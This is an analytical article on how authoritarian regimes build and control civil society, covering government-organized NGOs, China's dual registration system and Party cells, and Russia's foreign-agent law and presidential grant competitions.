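# Controlled civil society: regime-organized NGOs, official unions and state-run religious bodies

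## What controlled civil society is and why regimes build it

Civil society usually means the associations that people form outside the state, the market and the family, such as charities, trade unions, congregations, sports clubs and campaign groups. Controlled civil society consists of organizations that look like these but that a government founds, funds or staffs. They have boards, members and newsletters, and some send speakers to United Nations meetings, but their leaders ultimately answer to officials. The best-known type is the GONGO, or government-organized non-governmental organization (NGO). Different kinds of regime have long used such organizations. The Soviet Union ran its trade unions and supervised its bishops, China has official unions and official churches, Saudi Arabia and Egypt pay Islamic scholars, and Russia gives grants to friendly NGOs and penalizes others.

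### The ruler's problem

Rulers who can ban associations still have reasons to build them. In *NGOs and Authoritarianism*, the political scientist Andrew Heiss (2018) explains why bans alone serve rulers badly. Independent groups do useful work. They supplied 40 percent of health services in Zimbabwe in 1999, and even Greenpeace, a confrontational group, has an office in Beijing and helped to draft Chinese laws on renewable energy. Rulers may also get credit for this work. In Kenya, the researcher Jennifer Brass found that people thought better of their government when NGOs provided services, because they expected so little from it that any service pleased them. Groups also know things that officials do not, and some scholars use the term consultative authoritarianism for rule that lets supervised groups advise and report but denies them power.

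Associations threaten a regime because they help people coordinate. One person who protests alone will probably go to jail, while a hundred thousand who protest together probably will not, so each waits for the others to move first. Members of an association, whether a football club or a human rights group, know one another, know who keeps promises, and already have a meeting hall and a list of telephone numbers. Heiss credits Egyptian workers, students, youth movements and human rights NGOs with the protests that prepared the way for the fall of President Hosni Mubarak in 2011. In Latin America in the 1980s, officials dismissed by military governments founded private think tanks that became the nucleus of the opposition.

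Banning all civil society organizations would remove the services they provide along with the threat they pose to the regime. It would also take a great deal of force, which is risky because a secret police strong enough to hold down the population may be strong enough to overthrow the ruler. Heiss cites Suparna Chaudhry's findings that violent crackdowns on NGOs bring foreign condemnation and more unrest at home, and that governments tend to keep violence for immediate threats and use legislation against slower ones. By 2015, more than two-thirds of authoritarian countries permitted some kind of civil society organization.

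Sponsorship lets a regime keep the services that civil groups provide while removing most of the danger they pose. In Heiss's account, it does this by changing whom members depend on. Members of an ordinary club are tied mainly to one another. When a clinic appointment or a job depends on the club's patron in the ministry, members have less reason to rely on each other and more to lose by offending the patron, so the club becomes a poor place to plan a strike. Sponsored groups also let the government claim credit when a project succeeds and blame the organization when it fails. *The GONGO Show*, a short Global Americans commentary, makes the general point that autocrats sometimes find it more convenient to manipulate civic space than to close it.

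The claim that sponsoring groups is cheaper than a ban rests more on reasoning than on measurement. Sponsored groups cost money and still bring people together, and state-sponsored unions were among the most active anti-government protesters in Egypt and Tunisia in 2011. Heiss leaves open whether restrictive NGO laws help autocrats stay in office longer.

### What makes a GONGO a GONGO

*Conceptualizing Government-Organized Non-Governmental Organizations* (Hasmath, Hildebrandt and Hsu, 2019) offers a workable definition of a GONGO as a formally non-governmental organization that began at a government's behest and has leaders the government chose. Hasmath, Hildebrandt and Hsu spend much of the article warning against relying too heavily on origins, because a test based on them alone would misclassify organizations that have changed. The American charity March of Dimes started out of Franklin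 Roosevelt's White House to fight polio, but later became independent and took on birth defects. A government can also adopt a group that private citizens founded and appoint its leaders.

They propose a grid instead. One axis is whether the government founded the organization, which can never change. The other is the strength of its current ties to the government, through money or through rules such as registration, which can change a good deal. The Chinese-African People's Friendship Association has a government origin and strong ties, the March of Dimes has a government origin and weak ties, and Oxfam has a private origin and weak ties. They class both China's Amity Foundation and the British branch of the aid charity CARE as having private origins and strong ties. CARE's British branch got 46 percent of its funding from governments in the year to June 2015.

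That last pairing is a weakness of the grid, which doesn't separately account for what happens to a group that disobeys. A British charity that attacks a minister in the press may lose its next grant, while a Chinese foundation that does the same may lose its legal status, since organizations in China have generally needed a government sponsor to register. Hasmath and colleagues also concede that someone still has to work out how to measure the strength of ties.

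Moisés Naím, in *What Is a GONGO?* (2007), written when he edited the magazine *Foreign Policy*, took a darker view. He granted that some GONGOs are benign and others irrelevant, but he thought many dangerous, and he thought the worst of them operated at home, where they let undemocratic governments manage politics while looking democratic. The wives of Myanmar's ruling generals ran the Myanmar Women's Affairs Federation, which harshly criticized the opposition leader Aung San Suu Kyi. In Kyrgyzstan a national association of NGOs organized a petition asking President Askar Akayev, in power since 1991, to run again. (The version of the essay in the Washington Post, *Democracy's Dangerous Impostors* (2007), dates the petition to 2003, the other version to 2004.)

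Hasmath and colleagues find this language too loaded. They point to Azam, a Malaysian GONGO which, according to one study, achieved real development and environmental goals, although two of its three official objectives were the government's own. Azam's record does not answer Naím's complaint, which is about how sponsored groups affect independent ones. An organization can do a good job of cleaning a river and still take the place of one that would have sued the polluter. Hasmath and colleagues say only that it remains to be seen whether GONGOs push out grassroots groups. Naím lists bad cases but does not count harmless ones, so his "many" cannot be checked.

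### State money without state control

Naím also applied the label to the National Endowment for Democracy, an American body that supports democratic groups abroad with US government money. He disclosed that he sat on its board, defended it as transparent and independent, and then asked why readers should believe him. His answer was a rating system for NGOs, modeled on credit rating agencies. Government funding alone is a poor test of whether an organization is controlled, because a large share of charities in democracies would fail it.

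Alan Pifer, president of the Carnegie Corporation, an American grant-making foundation, had examined this problem forty years earlier. His 1967 essay in the foundation's *The Report of the President* described what he called the quasi nongovernmental organization. It was legally private and had its own trustees and staff, but it was created by federal action and funded wholly or mostly by federal money. His examples included non-profit corporations that advised the armed forces and about three-quarters of the more than 1,100 community action agencies, the local bodies of the federal anti-poverty programme.

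Pifer argued that the government needed these bodies to be independent because it was partly paying for objective advice. He said an organization needed at least three freedoms: to choose its own programmes within the law, to hire, fire and pay its own staff, and to reach and publish its own conclusions. He acknowledged that the organization would still be vulnerable, because the government could at any time "starve it to death financially" or use the threat to shape its work. His remedy was a fee on top of contract costs, about 5 percent for the defence advisers, which the organization could spend as it liked. His examples also included groups that the Central Intelligence Agency had secretly funded. He called that arrangement effective but bound to become embarrassing, because covert money did not fit free intellectual institutions. Pifer relied on his own judgment as a well-placed observer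 and made no systematic comparison, but his three freedoms remain a useful checklist.

Germany's party foundations are a larger and better documented case. Six receive federal money, and each is close to a political party, as the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung is to the Christian Democrats. They hold seminars, do research, award scholarships and run offices abroad. More than 90 percent of their funding comes from the federal budget, according to Facts about Germany's *Political foundations*. The federal total was about 660 million euros in 2019, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *State funding of political foundations must be based on a separate act* (2023). The same document describes the foundations as legally and organizationally independent of their parties and free to choose their subjects, though close to them in personnel and conviction. Foundations close to opposition parties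 receive money too. Tax law forbids the foundations to pass funds on to a party, as the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung explains.

Hasmath and colleagues class these foundations as PONGOs, or party-organized NGOs. Global Americans uses the same term for the groups that the Chinese Communist Party decided to set up inside domestic organizations. Both fit the term because of their origin, but readers can infer almost nothing from it about how either one behaves.

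The German arrangement is currently under strain from a dispute that also shows its safeguards. The court ruled in 2023 that parliament had violated the rights of the right-wing party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) by funding the other foundations, but not the one close to the AfD, without a separate statute to justify the difference. The law that followed requires loyalty to the constitution, though Verfassungsblog's *(Kein) Geld für die Desiderius-Erasmus-Stiftung* (2025) questions whether that test is itself constitutional. The interior ministry has held back the roughly 18 million euros that the AfD's foundation wanted for this year, as Bewarder, Diehl and colleagues reported in *Innenministerium gibt Millionen für AfD-Stiftung vorerst nicht frei*. In June the government told the Bundestag (2026) that its review was still running, and in September Deutschlandfunk's *Streit um Förderung*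 (2026) reported that the foundation had taken legal action against the minister. Officials can therefore withhold money, but a statute sets the criteria, a court has already ruled against parliament, and an organization refused funding can take the minister to court.

### Four questions for any organization

Taken together, these cases suggest four things to ask.

1. Who founded it?
2. Who pays for it, and can the payer stop at will?
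3. Who picks its leaders?
4. Can it refuse an instruction or criticize the government, and has it ever done so and survived?

The four answers can differ for the same organization. A German party foundation gets nearly all its money from the state but can still fight the state in court. The March of Dimes, like the Myanmar federation, had a government founder, but the two have little else in common. The choice of leaders and the ability to refuse are the best indicators of present control. The ability to refuse is also the hardest to observe, because a group that never criticizes the government may be afraid of it or may agree with it. The best evidence comes from moments when the group's members and the government clearly wanted different things.

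### How sponsorship affects independent groups

Writers on the subject often run together three effects that call for different evidence.

- Channelling draws people who would have organized independently into supervised organizations. Example: a politically restless young Russian joins Nashi, a pro-Kremlin youth movement, and not an opposition group.
- Capture brings an existing independent organization under outside control. Example: a sports club in Ramallah turned into a community office of the Palestinian National Authority, through which members could get medical help.
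- Crowding out means that an independent group loses members, money, attention or access because a sponsored one takes them. Example: the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria paid some 40 percent of its 800 million dollars in China to GONGOs before it left in 2013.

Even the Global Fund example counts as crowding out only if grassroots groups would otherwise have received the money, and some of them could not have handled a large grant or lacked the legal status to take one. Capture is much easier to show than channelling, because a researcher can follow one organization's leaders and funding over time, while showing channelling requires knowing what the members would have done if the sponsored group had not existed.

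Co-optation means winning the cooperation of potential opponents with positions, money or access, as when a strike leader accepts a salaried post in the official union. Lenin called organizations that link a ruling party to the masses "transmission belts", and scholars of China still use the term for government-organized NGOs (GONGOs) that connect the state, the Party and citizens. Political scientists use the term "state corporatism" for a system in which the state licenses a single organization for each social group and controls its leaders and demands.

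### Sponsorship and repression together

Governments that sponsor tame groups usually repress others at the same time, which complicates all the evidence on this subject. *The Changing Space for NGOs*, the introduction to a special issue of the journal *Voluntas*, describes authoritarian regimes as typically restricting some organizations while funding and collaborating with others.

Suppose a province has fifty independent youth clubs. The government arrests several of their leaders and, in the same year, opens a subsidized youth league with free summer camps. Three years later, ten clubs are left. Either the arrests or the camps may account for the whole loss. Quite possibly, though, the camps attracted people only because the clubs had become dangerous. In that case, sponsorship had a real effect but would have had little without the arrests.

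Repression and sponsorship are also hard to separate because the same fear can prompt both. Heiss reports that autocrats become more likely to restrict foreign funding for NGOs when aid from abroad increases, and that the likelihood nearly doubles if the increase comes during a competitive election. A government facing that threat also has reason to spend more on groups that support it. Ideally, researchers would compare places with equal repression but different levels of sponsorship. Such places are hard to identify with the available data, because counting laws doesn't show how officials enforce them. Egypt's 2002 NGO law, for instance, let the government expel some organizations and tolerate others as it chose.

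The main cases span about a century. The dates of the NGO laws below are those that Heiss gives.

| Case | Sponsored or supervised bodies | Key dates |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Party-led unions, Orthodox clergy | 1917–1991; Stalin allowed the election of a patriarch in 1943 |
| East Germany and Poland | Licensed churches under communist rule | 1940s to 1989 |
| China | Official unions and churches, GONGOs | Communist rule since 1949; Overseas NGO Law in force from January 2017 |
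| Russia | Grant-funded NGOs, youth movements | Restrictive NGO laws of 2006, 2012 and 2015 |
| Saudi Arabia | Salaried Islamic scholars | Council of Senior Scholars founded in 1971 |
| Egypt | Al-Azhar (mosque and university), official unions, NGOs | Al-Azhar law of 1961; NGO laws of 2002 and 2017 |

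## China's registration system and Party cells

A group of residents in a Chinese city who want to test their river's water every month and publish the results need a registration certificate to open a bank account in the group's name. To get the certificate, they need the agreement of both an official sponsor in their field of work and the civil affairs department, which keeps the register. Scholars call this dual registration, and Chinese officials call it dual management.

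### Finding a sponsor

The State Council, China's cabinet, set the basic rules for membership associations in its *Regulations on the Registration and Management of Social Organizations* (1998). Founders must get a sponsor's approval before they apply to register with the civil affairs department. Only a government department responsible for the field, or an organization the government has authorized, can act as sponsor. For a river protection group, the sponsor would probably be the city's environmental bureau, whose own failures the group may end up publicizing.

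A government bureau has little to gain by agreeing to sponsor a group. The sponsor reviews the group's annual report before civil affairs does, approves changes to its charter, receives reports on its donations, helps to investigate its offences and guides its liquidation, and may not charge for any of this. If the group embarrasses the city, the official who signed the approval has to explain why. Refusing carries little risk, because the 1998 regulations set no deadline for sponsors and do not require them to give reasons, whereas the civil affairs department must decide within sixty days and explain a refusal. A group can therefore fail to register without ever being formally refused.

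In the early 1990s, environmental officials would not sponsor Friends of Nature, one of China's first independent environmental groups, so it registered in 1994 as a branch of an academy for Chinese culture.

The sponsor's role has not shrunk since. Training slides from Sichuan province (宋, *2025年社会组织管理重要政策解读*) divide the supervision of social organizations into 38 duties: 11 for the registration authority, 9 for the sponsor and 18 for other departments. The sponsor's duties include special reviews of a group's Party work and foreign contacts.

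### One association per field

If the environmental bureau agrees, the group still has to meet the civil affairs authorities' requirements. The 1998 regulations require at least fifty individual members (or thirty institutions), fixed premises, full-time staff and, for a local association, 30,000 yuan. A group of forty residents with a borrowed room would not qualify, though a determined group could go on to meet the requirements.

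Under the 1998 regulations, civil affairs officials should refuse an application if an association with the same or a similar scope already exists in the same administrative district and "there is thus no need to set up another one". Most cities already have an official society for environmental science, so a new environmental group could be refused on this ground. The 1989 regulations, which the government issued less than five months after the army crushed the Tiananmen protests, had barred all duplicate associations within a district. The 1998 wording leaves officials some discretion, since they could decide that a second association is needed.

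This rule is the legal core of state corporatism in China. It applies even when the existing association is inactive, because the test is the association's scope, not its activity. Inactive associations are common. According to the Singapore newspaper 联合早报's *中国活跃社会组织数量下降 民政部出台注销指引*, the authorities dealt with 75,000 "zombie" organizations between 2021 and 2025, and officials complain that such bodies take up social resources.

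The regulations also bar associations from opening regional branches, so the river group could not set up a chapter in the next city downstream. People there would have to find their own sponsor and start again. The ban makes it harder for river groups to form a federation that would let people in different cities coordinate. New rules in force since August 2026 repeat the ban and extend it to branches for people who share a surname and branches whose scope closely matches another's, according to *陸民政部：社會團體禁設地域分支機構* from Taiwan's 聯合新聞網.

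The government has amended the 1998 regulations twice but still requires organizations to have a sponsor. The State Council's *Administrative Regulations on the Registration of Social Organizations* (2016) dropped separate approval for preparatory work but kept the requirement for the sponsor's consent. A 2018 draft would have merged the rules for associations, foundations and private service organizations into one regulation, but the cabinet was still amending the 1998 regulations separately in March 2026. That amendment dealt with mergers, debts and closure, according to Lexis China's *State Council to Revise Administrative Regulations on the Registration of Social Organizations* (2026).

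Since 2013 national policy has let some industry, science, charitable and community-service groups apply directly to the civil affairs authorities, without a sponsor. The Guangzhou Municipal Government lets many groups register this way, accepts associations with as few as fifteen members, and allows two or more in the same field if their names and logos clearly differ. The river group might well succeed there if officials treated it as a charity and not as a political nuisance. Direct registration removes the sponsor's veto, but the civil affairs authorities can still refuse an application.

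### Official bodies that need no permit

The 1998 regulations do not apply to the "people's organizations" that sit in the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, the state's main advisory body. These are the Party's mass organizations, including the All-China Federation of Trade Unions, the Communist Youth League and the All-China Women's Federation. Someone trying to organize outside the workplace is most likely to deal with the last two.

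The Youth League has more than 70 million members, mostly between 14 and 28, with branches in schools, universities and workplaces. It trains future Party members and runs volunteer programmes, and on many campuses it has supervised the student clubs. A student can join a League team to clean up a river, with equipment and transport provided, but would find it harder to publish pollution readings from a factory's outflow pipe.

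The Women's Federation, founded in 1949, has branches from Beijing down to the villages. It offers legal advice and training, and it pressed for the domestic violence law that took effect in 2016, so it is more than a front. It can also act as an official sponsor, which means founders of a women's group may need permission from an organization they would compete with.

Sponsors can also withdraw, as Peking University did in 2010 when it ended its affiliation with a well-known women's legal aid centre. The lawyers continued under another name until 2016, when they closed under official pressure, although the Women's Federation was working on some of the same problems.

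Sponsored organizations founded outside this exempt group must register, but they find it easier. Hasmath and colleagues cite research that GONGOs have an advantage over grassroots groups in registration and financial stability. The China Foundation for Poverty Alleviation, for example, was started by people who had held Party positions, and founders with that background don't need to persuade officials they don't know. The foundation's staff and money were also not fully separate from the relevant ministry.

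### After a refusal

A refused group can register as a business, carry on without registration or join an official body.

Registering as a business is quick and provides a bank account, but the group then owes business taxes, cannot appeal to the public for donations as a charity, and is open to inspection by officials. In July 2009 the tax authorities fined Gongmeng, a Beijing legal aid group that had registered as a company, about 1.4 million yuan. Civil affairs officials then shut its research centre, saying the centre had never registered.

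It is illegal for a social organization to operate without registration. The 1998 regulations require civil affairs departments to ban such activity and confiscate illegal property, and the police can impose penalties. In 2025 the Ministry of Civil Affairs issued a further 23 articles on the subject. They cover groups that never registered, groups that start work while still preparing to register, and groups that continue under an old name (Luo 2025, *Measures to Ban Illegal Social Organizations Issued*). Unregistered groups usually have to receive donations through someone's personal account, which exposes that person to accusations of fraud.

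Joining an official body is the safest choice. The residents could become a volunteer team under the Youth League or a committee of the environmental science society. They would get a room, a legal identity and perhaps a grant, but the host could replace their leaders or stop the water tests. If they join because every other route is closed, this is a clear example of channelling without arrests.

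### Why illegal groups survive

Many groups nevertheless operate openly without registration. Two accounts of why they can do so have shaped much of the later research.

Kang Xiaoguang and Han Heng argued in their 2008 article "Graduated Controls" that the Chinese state controls organizations according to how capable they are of organizing collective action against it and how useful their services are. The state bans political opposition. It runs trade unions and neighbourhood committees almost as parts of the government, restrains religious bodies (which register under separate rules), and supports business associations and official NGOs while supervising them through sponsors. It mostly leaves small grassroots groups and informal clubs alone. On this account, a group of forty people is too weak to be worth suppressing, but it could face tighter control if it succeeds.

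The scheme explains the broad pattern well, but it treats "the state" as one actor with one set of calculations. It also needs a measure of a group's capacity that doesn't depend on how officials treat the group. Otherwise any crackdown counts as proof that the group was dangerous, and no evidence could show the theory to be wrong.

In "Contingent Symbiosis" (2011), based on fieldwork among grassroots NGOs, Anthony Spires argued that illegal groups survive because local officials and activists are useful to each other. Officials tolerate a group that avoids democratic demands and meets a need that might otherwise turn into a grievance, such as care for migrant workers' children, and they can take credit for its work. Censorship also helps these groups survive, because news of local problems and of the groups themselves does not easily reach higher levels of government. Officials in different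 departments and places have different interests, so a group unwelcome in one district may find a protector in another. Some officials also learn from the groups they tolerate, a point Jessica Teets develops in her work on consultation.

The two accounts make different predictions about how neighbouring local governments will treat the same kind of group. Graduated control predicts similar treatment, since the group's capacity and usefulness are the same. Spires expects treatment to vary, because one mayor may depend on taxes from the chemical plant while another wants it closed. On Spires's account, who owns the plant matters more to the river group than national policy towards environmentalists.

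Fieldwork like Spires's tends to make survival look more common than it is, because researchers can interview groups that are still running far more easily than groups that officials have closed. Spires also wrote before the tightening of the past decade. By the ministry's count, officials took action against more than 8,000 illegal organizations between 2021 and 2025, or about 1,600 a year. The total number of unregistered groups is unknown but certainly far larger, so tolerance has probably narrowed without disappearing.

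### The Party inside registered groups

Registration determines whether a group may exist, and the Party has also tried to establish a presence inside registered groups. This effort predates its recent publicity. In 1998, the same year as the current regulations, the Party's Organization Department and the civil affairs ministry jointly issued the *Circular On Problems Related To The Creation of Party Organizations*. Under the Party's constitution, any social organization with at least three full Party members should form a Party organization, usually a branch, commonly called a Party cell.

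The campaign intensified greatly after 2015, when the Party's central leadership issued an opinion on Party-building in social organizations. Groups with too few members could share a joint branch with others, and higher Party bodies could send an instructor to groups with none. The opinion asked cells to give their views on important decisions, large payments and donations, and foreign activities, and it encouraged the same people to serve in the cell and in management. Cells therefore have the formal power to advise but not to decide, though this limit means little when the director is also the Party secretary.

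The draft 2026 charter of 北京佑安爱心家园 (2026), a Beijing association that works on HIV and chronic liver disease, commits it to the Party's overall leadership and to setting up a Party organization that carries out the Party's policies. Its sponsor is the city's health commission, and it also accepts supervision from a Party-building body. Some Chinese NGOs active at the UN have similar clauses in their charters. Since January 2026, the civil affairs ministry's inspection rules (民政部, *社会团体年度检查办法*, 2025) have also required associations to report on their Party organization and Party work when they submit their annual papers.

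In 2023 the Party created a Central Society Work Department to coordinate this work. It took over Party-building in national industry associations from two other Party committees, and community governance and social work policy from the civil affairs ministry. It also guides Party-building in private firms and newer kinds of social organization. The ministry kept the register, and the new department does not replace the sponsor. For industry associations that have a sponsor, *关于推动行业协会商会深化改革的意见* (2026), an opinion from the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council (中共中央办公厅、国务院办公厅), leaves Party work under the sponsor's own Party organization, with guidance from society work departments. The department's reach extends to matters as small as awards, which social organizations need approval to give out under *社会组织评比表彰活动管理办法* (民政部、中央社会工作部, 2026), issued jointly by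 the ministry and the department in July 2026.

### How much the cells change

China had 872,119 registered social organizations at the end of 2024, according to official figures reported by 聯合新聞網. These included 380,985 associations, 9,801 foundations and 481,333 private non-enterprise units, such as private schools and care homes. The total had fallen for three years in a row.

The Party reported having cells in 303,000 social organizations at the end of 2017, or 61.7 percent of the total. That percentage implies a total of about 491,000, but the civil affairs register then held roughly 760,000 organizations, which would put coverage at about 40 percent. The Party's total may leave out some kinds of organization, but either way the 61.7 percent figure is a poor guide to the share of registered groups that had a cell.

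Counts of Party cells also include idle ones. If three employees of a dance school are Party members, the school can have a cell that meets to read speeches and never discusses the school. *中 사회단체도 ‘당 영도’ 명시… 당국 통제력 강화*, in the Korean newspaper 세계일보, reports that under the 2026 rules on associations' branches, even associations that do not meet the conditions for a cell must hold Party activities when told to. Such rules encourage paperwork, and the official totals do not distinguish a cell that vetoed a foreign grant from one that only filed minutes.

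Managers can have good reasons to want a Party cell. A Party secretary may know the official who decides on a permit, and showing loyalty requires little of the organization. The rating system adds an incentive. The Ministry of Civil Affairs' *社会组织评估管理办法* (2026) makes Party leadership a principle of the assessment. Under these rules, the state encourages organizations rated 3A or higher to take on government contracts, and those rated 4A or higher may get a simpler annual inspection. For a care home that depends on city contracts, the benefits of a good Party record may outweigh any freedom it gives up.

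Patricia Thornton, a political scientist cited by Hasmath and colleagues, suggests that as Party and state grew apart after 1978, the Party needed to organize its own social groups to stay relevant. If she is right, Party cells and Party-run groups exist at least partly to give the Party a place in people's daily lives, whether or not they change what existing charities do.

Outsiders rarely see records of decisions that a group reversed after its Party cell objected, which would be the best evidence of the cell's influence. The authorities' older powers are easier to trace. Officials audit an association before it changes its legal representative, and sponsors approve its charter. *中国进一步健全社会组织退出机制* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster 央视新闻, explains that supervising authorities can also have an industry association merged or ended without any internal vote. A cell gives the authorities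 a regular listener inside a group that they could already close.

### Foreign money and partners

The river group might still seek a grant from abroad. *New Civil Society Regulations To Apply Same Restrictions to Domestic, Foreign Groups* (2006), a note by CECC, a US congressional commission, reported that a senior civil affairs official said in December 2005 that the government planned to bring foreign groups under dual management. That happened in January 2017, when the foreign NGO law took effect. The law puts the police in charge of registration, and Heiss notes that each foreign NGO must also have a supervisory unit, typically a ministry or a government-run NGO. It also confines foreign groups to fields such as education, technology, sport and poverty relief.

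Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the Evolving Foreign NGO Regulatory Landscape in China* (2026) describes two ways for a foreign NGO to work legally in China. It can open a representative office if its parent organization has been active abroad for at least two years. Without an office, it can run a temporary project of up to a year with a Chinese partner, which must be a state organ, mass organization, public institution or social organization. The partner must notify the authorities at least fifteen days before the project starts.

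Unregistered groups and groups registered as businesses are not on that list. A foreign foundation that wants to fund a one-year water testing project will therefore have to approach the environmental science society or the Youth League, even if it would rather fund the residents. Dual registration determines which groups are eligible, and the foreign NGO law steers foreign money to them. Together, these rules crowd out other groups even when foreign donors have nothing against them.

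More than a thousand foreign groups had gained permanent or temporary legal status under the law by May 2018, according to Heiss, and ten of them worked on labour issues. The count leaves out groups that left China or never applied.

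## Grants, foreign-agent labels and youth movements in Russia

A group that wanted to test river water in a Russian city could start more easily than one in China because it would not need an official sponsor. Russia's justice ministry registered more than 12,000 new non-profit organizations a year in 2023 and 2024. After registration, the state can cripple the group by labeling it a foreign agent or make it dependent through grants. Since 2005 the Kremlin has also built youth movements that could compete for the group's younger members.

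### The foreign-agent label

Parliament passed the foreign-agent law in July 2012, a few months after the largest street protests in Moscow since the early 1990s. The law applied to non-governmental organizations that received money from abroad and took part in "political activity", which could mean almost any attempt to influence the authorities and might even include sending test results to the mayor. According to the investigative outlet The Insider, the Russian term suggests a spy for a hostile power. Since 2014 the Justice Ministry has been able to put organizations on the register without their consent. The original law exempted the protection of plants and animals, but the ministry still labelled the environmental group Ecodefence a foreign agent.

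Ecodefence and other groups took Russia to the European Court of Human Rights and won in 2022. The *Rule 9.2 submission on the implementation of individual and general measures* (2026), by the Russian legal aid group OVD-Info and the human rights organization Memorial, summarizes the judgment. The court found that officials enforcing the foreign-agent law did not have to show any link between foreign money and political activity. It also found that the law in effect made groups choose between foreign and domestic funding, although domestic money for sensitive causes was scarce. A group that gave up its foreign grant therefore had to find a Russian funder, and the state was an obvious candidate. Russia has not complied with the judgment.

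The law then gradually stopped requiring foreign funding. Parliament extended it to media outlets in 2017 and to individuals in 2019. Under a new version, in force since December 2022, any foreign support or "influence" is enough for designation. Deputy Justice Minister Oleg Sviridenko has said that only 4 percent of those designated in 2025 would have qualified on foreign funding alone, according to Meduza's *Russia's Justice Ministry says 96% of new 'foreign agents' receive no foreign funding* (2026). The register held 75 organizations in July 2019, and by 2026 the ministry had added more than 1,200 people and organizations to it.

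The ministry now uses the label mainly to mark critics. OVD-Info attributes 80 percent of the 215 designations in 2025 to statements against the war in Ukraine. In autumn 2026 the ministry labelled Rassvet, an opposition group whose founder had tried to run for president in 2024. It accused the group of spreading false information and discrediting the electoral system, according to UA.News' *Russia labels two opposition groups as foreign agents*. Rassvet denies receiving any foreign money.

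A person or organization with the label must:

- put a long disclaimer on every publication and social media post;
- report to the justice ministry on its finances and activities every quarter;
- have rent, royalties, dividends and the proceeds of property sales paid into a special account, which it cannot use until it loses the label;
- stay out of elections, both as a candidate and as an observer;
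- do without state funding, paid advertising and any educational work.

A report is required even for a quarter in which nothing happened. The Institute for Law and Public Policy, a research organization, challenged this requirement in the Supreme Court because the statute referred only to reporting changes. The court rejected the challenge in November 2025, and parliament then added the requirement to the law, The Insider reported.

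Until October 2025, prosecutors could bring criminal charges against "foreign agents" only after two administrative violations within a year. A law that Putin signed that month reduced the threshold to one violation, with a penalty of up to two years in prison, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Signs Law Making It Easier to Prosecute 'Foreign Agents'*. A missing disclaimer can now be enough to start the process. OVD-Info counted 1,058 administrative cases in 2025, up from 750 the year before, and 25 criminal sentences, up from one. The new rule applied for less than three months of 2025, so most of that increase probably happened under the old one.

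Amendments in June 2026 tightened supervision again. ICNL's *Amendments to Russia's Foreign Agents Legislation* (2026), a brief from an organization that studies non-profit law, lists the main changes. Banks will have three working days to hand over a foreign agent's records on request. Anyone whose request to leave the register is refused must wait a year before trying again. Labelled groups may no longer commission or carry public-interest advertising, such as health campaigns, and they lose some of the legal safeguards against inspections. The government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta quoted the speaker of parliament, Vyacheslav Volodin, as saying that the requests to banks can also cover people the ministry may label in future.

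The label also affects people close to the organization. In September 2026 the ministry added the newspaper Novaya Gazeta, whose longtime editor Dmitry Muratov shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, to the foreign-agent registry. People whom the ministry lists as "participants" in a labelled organization must mark their own posts about its work and can be liable for its violations, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian authorities add Novaya Gazeta to 'foreign agents' registry* (2026). A volunteer with a state job therefore has a good reason to leave an organization before it is labelled.

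### Undesirable and extremist organizations

A foreign agent may still operate, at least in law, but a 2015 law on "undesirable organizations" lets prosecutors ban foreign groups without a court ruling. Russians who organize a banned group's work risk up to six years in prison. OVD-Info counted 342 banned organizations in March 2026. The river group could therefore commit a crime by accepting help from a banned foreign foundation, even if the foundation was legal when the two first made contact.

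The "extremist" label is harsher and applies to Russian groups. On 9 April 2026 the Supreme Court banned the Memorial movement as extremist, in a single closed hearing without Memorial's lawyers. Memorial had documented Soviet repression and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2022. In June officials added OVD-Info and 35 other organizations to the list of extremists, apparently because of that ruling, Human Rights Watch (2026) reported. Taking part in an extremist organization or giving it money carries up to 12 years in prison. Memorial's main organizations had been labeled foreign agents for years before courts dissolved them in 2021, so the foreign-agent label can be a step toward the extremist one.

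### How a grant competition works

In his 2004 address to parliament, eight years before the 2012 foreign-agent law, Putin contrasted the thousands of NGOs that did constructive work with those that cared only about getting grants, especially foreign ones. The state began giving grants to NGOs it considered constructive in 2006, and the Public Chamber, a state advisory body, ran the first competition. Up to nine organizations then distributed the money by their own criteria, and critics complained of favouritism. The Presidential Grants Fund replaced them in 2017.

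*Outsourcing Social Policy, Controlling Civil Society* (2025), a study from George Washington University's Russia Program, describes the fund's rules. For the river group, a competition would go like this.

1. The group checks that it is eligible. It must have been on the register for more than a year. Political parties and organizations that state bodies founded may not apply.
2. It enters one of two regular competitions a year. It picks a category, such as social services, health, human rights or the environment, and describes its aims, its budget and the people it will serve.
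3. Reviewers score the application. Nearly 40 percent of the assessment concerns earlier projects, the team's experience and the resources that the group itself will contribute.
4. A coordinating committee settles the list of winners. Its chair is Sergei Kiriyenko, first deputy head of Putin's administration.
5. The fund publishes the applications and the results. Winners also enter a register of "socially oriented" organizations, which gives them access to tax benefits and subsidies.

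The fund is more open than many foundations in democracies, which makes it possible to study in detail. Between 2017 and 2025 it received 176,404 applications from 45,215 organizations. The share of applications that won grants peaked at 23 percent in 2020 and has been below 16 percent since 2023.

The top 5 percent of organizations received more than 43 percent of the grant money. Their applications typically succeeded 50 to 60 percent of the time, against 10 to 15 percent for the rest. Some of this gap is to be expected, because the study selected the top group by how much it had won. Better evidence comes from first-time applicants, who have made up about a fifth of the field since 2021 but were fewer than a tenth of the winners in 2024.

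The scoring rule would produce much of this without any political bias, since a group with no completed projects starts at a large disadvantage. It also suits a government that prefers organizations it already knows. Some of the biggest winners have personal ties to officials. Maria Lvova-Belova, now the president's commissioner for children's rights, once led Quarter Louis, which works with disabled people, and her sister runs it today. The rule against state-founded applicants does not cover such ties.

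### Who gets the money

Most of the grant money pays for ordinary charity. Laruelle and Howells (2020), in *Ideological or Pragmatic?*, analysed 8,430 grants worth almost 18 billion rubles. Of the 50 largest, 36 went to classic philanthropy, such as support for talented children and disabled people, palliative care and mental health. They found no identifiably conservative agenda in the 50 best-funded projects in the family category, several of which dealt with domestic violence. Projects on historical memory were more ideological, and about two-thirds of the 100 they examined concerned military history or military-patriotic education.

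The Russia Program found that more and more grant applicants use patriotic language, but the number of winning applications with such language stayed at around 400 to 500 a year, apart from a jump in 2020 for the 75th anniversary of victory in the Second World War. Applicants seem to believe that patriotic language helps them win grants, but on this evidence they are mostly wrong.

A hospice that depends on the fund still has a strong reason to keep quiet about the war, so the better test is how the fund treats organizations that have displeased the government.

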